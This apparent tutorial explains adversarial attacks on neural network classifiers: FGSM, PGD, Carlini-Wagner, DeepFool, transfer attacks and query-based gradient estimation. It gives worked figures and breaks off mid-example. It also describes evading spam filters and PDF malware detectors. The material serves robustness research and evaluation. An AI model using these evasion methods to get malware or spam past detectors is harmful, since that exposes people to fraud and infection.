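# Adversarial attacks on neural network inputs at test time, and why robustness to them is hard to establish

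## What adversarial examples are and how they were found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labeled the original correctly gives the altered copy an unrelated label. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists the same kind of attack on speech recognition, text, video, malware detection and network intrusion detection.

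One reason to study these inputs is security, since spammers and malware authors already have a motive to get past classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that, even without an attacker, a deliberate search for the worst case can reveal rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, the chance of seeing a failure in a million trials is just under 0.1%, so the system will look almost exactly like one that never fails.

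### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for gray images or three per pixel for color, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. It labels the image with the most probable class. A neural network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function.

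Training a model means choosing its weights. The trainer picks a loss function L(x, y), which is small when the model gives the correct label y of an input x a high probability, and large when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The trainer computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

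An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each input value. The resulting list of slopes is the input gradient, written ∇ₓL(x, y), and it points in the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest. For a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, the gradient of the score is the list of weights and is the same for every input. For a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so an attacker who takes several steps has to recompute it after each one.

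### The formal definition

Write C(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to x, and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The attacked input x + δ is an adversarial example if

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the perturbation limit, the largest size the attacker may use. Many authors also require that the classifier gets the original x right, though Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies. The definition rests on an assumption that does not appear in the formula: no change of size ε alters what the input really is. For small changes to pixels this is safe enough. For malware the size of the change hardly matters, and the real constraint is that the altered program must still do its damage.

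There are several ways to measure size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the ones in common use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker may alter every pixel, as long as none of them moves far.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
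- The ℓ0 measure counts how many pixels differ at all. An ℓ0 limit allows the attacker to turn a few pixels from black to white but forbids a faint change everywhere.

None of these matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Researchers use them because they are precise and an optimizer can work with them.

Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, a common choice for small color images, lets each value move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A mid-gray value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 color image by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the pixel scale.

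Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labeled images. MNIST has grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has color images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet has much larger photographs and, in its usual form, 1,000 classes. Larger images give the attacker more values to change, so the changes can be extremely faint. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step out of 255.

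### What the attacker may do, and how to keep score

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Adversarial examples belong to evasion attacks, which change inputs at test time but not the training data or the model's weights. In a poisoning attack, the attacker intervenes earlier by adding bad examples to the training data or tampering with the weights. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. For example, someone who sends malware needs the detector to label it "legitimate" and gains nothing if the detector mistakes it for a different virus.

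What an attacker can do depends heavily on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and its defense, including the weights, and can therefore compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the type of model but has to guess the weights. Real attackers often have less than white-box access. According to NIST, researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

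A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each one up to the limit. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure, because an exact value requires finding the worst perturbation for every input, which is usually intractable. Researchers instead run a particular attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and 600 of them stay correct under the attack. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack might cause errors on another 200 images, lowering the figure to 40%, but the 350 that the first attack caused the model to misclassify would still count as errors. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

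### Spam filters and malware detectors

Evasion attacks on machine learning are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, trace the first work on them to spam filtering in 2004. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, attacked naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. The filter gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The easiest attack is to add words with strongly "legitimate" weights until the total drops below the threshold. In a test on 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when the messages were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message.

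Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated this attack, and it missed only 93. But they assumed that the attacker didn't know about the new filter and kept targeting the old one.

Their attacker also knew every weight in the filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer could do with less knowledge, using two types of filter trained on mail that Hotmail users had labeled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Words that are common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked far better, and 150 or fewer from a well-chosen list got half of the blocked spam through. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough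 to do the same. To find them, the spammer changed a legitimate message word by word toward a spam message until the filter blocked it. The message was then just barely spam, so any single word that got it through again was a good word to add.

All of these filters were linear, and for some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who had built a detector for malicious PDF files. It used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes, and in this case the boundary could curve. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the low success rate to the attack, which suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a curved boundary.

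A better attack came the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), described the classifier by a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

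where d is a measure of distance and d_max plays the part of ε. The method is gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of g, takes a small step against it, moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if it has strayed outside, and repeats until the score stops falling. Later attacks on deep networks, above all projected gradient descent (PGD), follow the same scheme. Note that the goal is the lowest possible score, well past the boundary. An input that only just crosses over is easy to stop, since the defender can shift the threshold slightly.

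As a demonstration, the team altered an image of a handwritten "3" so that a linear SVM classified it as a "7". The total gray-level change was at most 5,000 across 784 pixels, or about 6 levels per pixel on average. The main test was on malware detectors that counted keywords in PDF files. Deleting an object tends to corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got nearly every malicious file past the linear SVM. Evading the curved SVM took somewhat more. An attacker who did not know the model and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

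The neural networks in this experiment at first seemed much more robust than the SVMs. This was because g was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped almost at once. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the attacked file toward known legitimate files, which gave the descent a direction to follow. Evasion then became much more successful, because the search could now reach adversarial examples that it had previously missed.

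### The discovery in deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were trying to understand what deep image classifiers learn. According to Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label and expected it to be meaningful, such as a different background or a reshaped object. The changes they found were almost invisible. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". NIST credits both this team and Biggio's group with independently discovering the gradient-based method.

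For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimizer, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. They therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimized

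c · |δ| + L(x + δ, t),

where L is now the loss for the wrong label t, so that lowering it makes t more probable. The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation. If c is too high, δ stays tiny and the label does not change; if it is too low, the label changes but δ is bigger than necessary. A search over c finds the best compromise. For each value of c they solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that uses gradients together with an estimate of how the gradients themselves change. The procedure would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, that is, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural network losses are not, so the perturbations it finds may be larger than the smallest ones that exist.

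The method found an adversarial example for every image on every network tested, and each was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, labeled a set of pictures "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 per value, less than two steps on a 255-step scale.

The most complete measurements are on MNIST. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the average distortion that reduced each model's accuracy on its training images to 0%, and the errors that random Gaussian noise caused on the same images. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

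| Model | Clean test error | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Error under noise of 0.1 | Error under noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
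| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The network with two layers of 100 units classified every training image correctly and got 1.64% of the test images wrong. An adversarial distortion averaging 0.058, about 15 steps out of 255, was enough to make it misclassify every training image. Random noise five times as large caused errors on 5% of them. In another comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. For the linear classifiers, stronger weight decay more than doubled the distortion the attack needed, but the resulting classifier misclassified a fifth of clean test images.

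To test whether the flaws were particular to each network, the team fed the images they had made for one model to the others. Images made for the 200-unit network caused a 20.3% error rate on the 100-unit network, but the reverse test gave only 6.6%. Images made for the linear model with very strong weight decay caused a 48.1% error rate on the 100-unit network, though these carried more than twice the usual distortion, which must account for part of the effect.

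A stricter test used separate training data. The team split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then altered the test images by the minimum distortion needed to defeat A, about 0.06. B misclassified 26.2% of these altered images and C misclassified 5.9%, which is only modestly above C's error rates of 2.1% on clean images and 2.4% under random noise of equal size. When the team scaled the perturbations up to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rates rose to 98% on B and 43% on C, while random noise of that size still caused error rates under 3%.

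Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much a network could magnify a small change to its input. Each layer can magnify a change by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors is a limit for the whole network. For the eight layers of AlexNet that they list, the factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but this large one does not prove that they exist, because the actual magnification may be far smaller than the limit.

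These findings are hard to reconcile. A network that does well on new images should have learned something general about digits or animals, yet a standard optimizer found a misclassified input very close to every image it started from. Random noise almost never produces such inputs. Overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorize accidents of its training data, would explain failures peculiar to one network, but it does not easily explain why a network trained on entirely different images shares so many of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a point picked at random is almost never rational. They wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

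## Finding a perturbation with full access to the model

The L-BFGS search that first found adversarial examples in deep networks is slow because it solves a full optimization problem for every trial value of the constant c. An attacker with white-box access can use faster methods, the fastest of which takes a single step. Why one step can be enough is easiest to see in a linear model.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

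Suppose a classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from n input values, where the w's are weights and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can set each δᵢ separately to anything between −ε and ε. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the best choice is δ = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by

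ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. An attacker who wants a lower score flips all the signs.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the score by only 0.0003 per input value, but by about 0.96 in total. Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), and the classifier starts out 70% sure of that label. The attack then lowers this to 47%, and the label changes. With random signs, most of the terms cancel and the total shift is typically ε × 0.01 × √n, or about 0.017, which moves the 70% by less than half a percentage point. The attack's shift is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 55 here and grows with image size.

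This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They then applied it to neural networks by treating the loss as if it were linear near x. The input gradient takes the place of w, and the attacked input is

x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and steps in the opposite direction to lower it.

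For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell MNIST 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. People can still read the digits after changes of this size, because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. On all ten digits, the same attack made a softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to many classes) misclassify 99.9% of the images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

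The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues is a photograph of a panda. A perturbation of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave it. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, but others have since disputed this explanation.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

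FGSM often fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and Wagner used it for targeted attacks with randomly chosen target labels, allowing any ε. It produced the target label for 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images. An attack that took many small steps of the same kind succeeded for 100% and 99%, respectively.

A network's loss is a curved function of its input, and the gradient at x gives the slope only at x. Suppose that changing one input value by δ raises the loss by 2δ − 20δ², and that ε = 0.1. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM changes the value by the full 0.1, which returns the loss to its starting level. The loss is highest at δ = 0.05. With thousands of input values, the best direction for one pixel also depends on how the others have changed, and the attacker can only account for this by recomputing the gradient.

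Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so at every step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it works as follows for an ℓ∞ limit:

1. Start at a random point x⁰ within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move every input value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
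3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Any value more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If the label has not changed, start again from a new random point.

The attack succeeds on an image if any of the runs does. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it is strictly gradient ascent, since the attacker wants a high loss. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still lists PGD among the most popular white-box attacks.

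Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps strengthen the attack on two networks they had trained on attacked inputs to make the networks harder to attack. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
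| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, longer run, 20 random starts | 89.3% (100 steps) | not reported |

Someone who tested the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have put its robust accuracy more than ten points too high.

PGD's fixed step size is a weakness. In the one-input example, steps of 0.02 take the attacker to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the attack then swings between 0.04 and 0.06 without reaching the peak at 0.05. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss on real networks levels off in a similar way after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised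 the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point it has found. In the example, halving the step to 0.01 takes the attacker from 0.04 to exactly 0.05. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 published models. Croce and Hein also made it the core of AutoAttack, a standard test for image classifiers.

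### What 100,000 restarts can and cannot rule out

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, a point higher than those around it. This is not guaranteed to be the highest point within the perturbation limit. If much higher points were common, robust accuracy measured with PGD would be nearly meaningless.

Mądry and colleagues investigated this with five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the region would be. But their loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary networks and networks trained on attacked inputs. They conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary ("first-order" means using gradients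 but no information about curvature).

The experiment is good evidence of what gradient methods find from random starting points. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out isolated, higher maxima that these methods rarely reach. All 100,000 runs also used the same loss function and update rule, so a fault in either would affect every run in the same way. For example, if the gradient were zero everywhere, the final losses might well be clustered too.

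Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, describe a case in which random restarts can miss an adversarial example. A linear classifier has a single input and three classes. Raising the input favors one wrong class, but not enough for it to overtake the correct class within the perturbation limit. The other wrong class does overtake it if the input is lowered far enough. PGD moves the input in the direction that favors whichever wrong class is ahead at the starting point. Half of all random starts therefore lead to the wrong end of the interval, so two starts succeed only 75% of the time. In a million trials on random linear classifiers of this kind, PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the adversarial examples that existed. The remedy is to aim each run at a different wrong class, which always works for a linear model.

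On the two networks in the table, this attack lowered accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues lowered the MNIST figure to 88.21% by carefully tuning ordinary PGD. So two years of work on stronger attacks reduced the original measurements by only one or two points, as expected if the conjecture is roughly right for these networks.

A more direct check is to compute the smallest perturbation exactly, which is feasible for very small networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units and used a verification program to find the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that produced a given wrong label. In the 38 of 90 cases where the program finished, the best perturbation from a gradient attack averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The averages are close,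 but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the true minimum and then settled in a worse local one. Random starting points did not help much. A small step toward the true minimum did help, but an attacker doesn't know where that minimum is. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also used exact search to find adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack had missed, on networks that included some with 100,000 units or more.

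### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD take ε as given. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as the original L-BFGS search did.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), again starts from the linear case. If a classifier with two classes decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, its boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way across runs at right angles to it. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

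δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²,

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01, ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55, so an input with a score of 0.96 lies about 1.74 from the boundary.

For a network, DeepFool replaces f with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where that approximation is zero, and repeats until the label changes. This resembles Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the approximate boundary with every other class and moves toward the nearest one. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so the attacker lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

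DeepFool usually needs fewer than three rounds. On a CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, against 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. It took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50. Comparing in ℓ2 is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which is designed for ℓ∞ limits, but DeepFool's perturbations on that network were also about a third the size of FGSM's in ℓ∞. The method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that it finds the smallest perturbation.

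Carlini and Wagner went back to the L-BFGS formulation and changed nearly every part of it. Their ℓ2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label t. They tried seven versions of f, and the one they chose uses the logits, the raw class scores Z₁, Z₂, … that a network computes just before it turns them into probabilities:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

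The inner difference measures how far the strongest rival class leads the target class, and it falls to zero when the two are tied. With κ = 0, raising the target's score beyond that point does not lower the objective, so the attack can focus on shrinking δ. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by that margin, which is useful when the attacker wants the model to make the mistake with high confidence.

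The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. PGD clips them after each step, which interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead write each attacked pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimize over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel. They can then use Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable.

The attacker must also choose the constant c, and the best choice is usually the smallest value that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. The attacker finds this value by binary search. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they used 20 rounds of search, each with 10,000 optimization steps.

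They adapted the attack to the other two measures of size. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so plain gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, and makes no progress. Their version penalizes every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails.

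The ℓ2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with an average length of 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose the easiest wrong label. It took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ℓ2 attacks, though never more than a few minutes per image. Under ℓ∞ the advantage was small or absent. On CIFAR-10, an attack that took many small sign steps needed a perturbation of only 0.0078, while the more elaborate attack needed 0.0092.

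### Why the loss function matters

An attacker who wants a wrong label has to climb something smoother than the label itself, and cross-entropy, the loss used in training, is the obvious candidate. It can fail completely. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …). With two classes, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss works out as

p_wrong × (∇z_wrong − ∇z_correct).

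The term in brackets gives the direction that increases the wrong class's logit relative to the correct one's, and the factor in front is the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class's logit is higher by 5, that factor is 0.0067. Such a small factor doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the label of any input, but it raises the lead to 500 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Zero has no sign, so PGD stays where it started. The network looks perfectly robust, although its adversarial examples haven't changed. The margin loss, z_wrong − z_correct, avoids this problem because it has the same gradient without the factor. Carlini and Wagner used this loss to attack defensive distillation,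 a defense that produced networks with logits about 80 times larger than normal.

Croce and Hein found the same fault in published defenses. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, which Auto-PGD reduced only to 79.67% with cross-entropy but to 41.16% with a different loss aimed at specific wrong classes. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax also restored much of the attack's strength. In the worst case in their tests, a model kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0% under the other loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, shows that the problem persists. One iterative attack with cross-entropy left 16% accuracy even at ε = 255/255, where the attacker may replace the whole image.

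The margin loss has a scale problem too, since a defender could shrink the logits until their differences vanish. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference of logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

−(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_first − z_third),

where the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, it equals −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

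Across 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The best version of ordinary PGD left 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%. On these models, changing the loss from cross-entropy lowered accuracy several times as much as improving the step size. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most reliable on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy, and that switching between losses during a run lowered measured accuracy by about another percentage point.

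### Fixed limit or minimum size

A fixed-limit attack such as PGD tests whether changing an input by at most ε can produce a wrong label. The share of test inputs for which it finds no such change is the robust accuracy at that ε. A minimum-size attack such as DeepFool estimates the size of the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

The second kind of answer, a distance for each image, contains more information because it gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε. Averaging the distances loses that information, including whether the more robust of two models changes with ε, the limit on the attacker's changes. Suppose half of model A's images lie 0.001 from a wrong label and half lie 0.1 away, while all of model B's lie 0.04 away. Model A has the larger average distance, 0.0505. But at ε = 0.03, A keeps 50% of its accuracy and B keeps all of it, while at ε = 0.05, A still keeps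 50% and B keeps none.

Fixed-limit attacks and attacks that find minimum sizes can each be used for the other's purpose. A fixed-limit attack finds minimum sizes if the attacker repeats it with smaller and larger values of ε. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each attack on its whole curve of accuracy against ε, and an attack scored 100% if it matched the best result of any attack on every image. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the best implementation of Auto-PGD scored 97.5%. Five libraries' versions of FGSM had similar scores, the lowest 62.9%, and one library's version of DeepFool scored 46.8%. Under ℓ2, Auto-PGD tied for first at 92.9% with an attack built to find minimum sizes. The Carlini and Wagner attack did poorly under ℓ∞, but its usual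 settings use far more than 2,000 passes.

None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all rescaled the gradient so that its magnitude did not determine the step length. The implementation mattered about as much as the algorithm. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two had different default losses, cross-entropy in the original and DLR in the other.

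## Attacks without access to the model, and attacks in the physical world

FGSM, PGD and other gradient attacks need the model's weights, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep secret. An attacker without the weights can create adversarial inputs using a different model and hope that they also fool the target. They can also query the target many times and learn from its answers, which may be class probabilities or only labels.

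### Attacking a substitute

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that images made for one network often defeat another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this against a classifier that they could reach only over the internet. They uploaded the MNIST training images to MetaMind, a company whose service trained a classifier automatically and then returned a label for any image they sent. The classifier was 94.97% accurate, and they knew nothing about its architecture. They built a substitute for it as follows:

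1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the images with those labels.
4. Make a copy of each image and move it a small step along the sign of the gradient of the substitute's output for that label. Adding the copies doubles the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, querying the target only about the new images.

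Step 4 produces images in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, so the new labels help the substitute reproduce the target's decision boundaries. When the team used random noise to choose the queries, the substitute did not learn.

The team drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 images in six rounds. The resulting substitute classified only 67.00% of MNIST test images correctly, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images that the team made by applying FGSM to the substitute at ε = 0.3. A substitute can therefore be a poor classifier and still be useful to an attacker. When the team started from 150 MNIST test images instead, the misclassification rate was 84.24%. Similar attacks on models that the team had created with Amazon's and Google's services caused error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

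Papernot and colleagues found a transfer rate of 76% when the substitute copied the target's architecture, and 43% to 66% with eight other architectures. They concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but the difference matters to an attacker who has to guess the target's architecture.

Hiding the target's gradients does not stop this attack, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients instead. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine published defenses against attackers who trained substitutes on labels from the defended model. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with no defense.

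Adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another, but making the other network give a particular wrong label is much harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, made adversarial examples for each of five ImageNet networks and tested them on the other four. With untargeted attacks, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. With targeted attacks, they gave the intended label to at most 4% of the images.

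Their solution was to attack several networks at once. If pᵢ(t | x + δ) is the probability that network i gives to the target label t, the attacker minimizes

−log( α₁p₁(t | x + δ) + … + αₖpₖ(t | x + δ) ),

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The idea is that a perturbation that works on several networks is more likely to work on another. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together, the fifth gave the intended label to between 11% and 46% of the images. These perturbations were fairly large, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 steps out of 255.

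They also sent 200 of their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service they had not used to build the attack. Of the images made using one network, 57% received labels unrelated to their content, and 2% received labels close to the target. For images made using four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The team judged by eye which labels counted as close.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

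If the target returns class probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. They query the model with one input value raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then divide the difference in probability by the distance between the two points. This finite-difference method takes two queries per input value. Inception v3 accepts color images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so one gradient would take more than half a million queries.

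Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the values at once. They draw n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, with every component of each taken from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If P(x) is the probability of the target label and σ is a small step, their estimate of the gradient is

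g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

Suppose an input has two values and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (2, −1). Let P = 0.200 and σ = 0.01.

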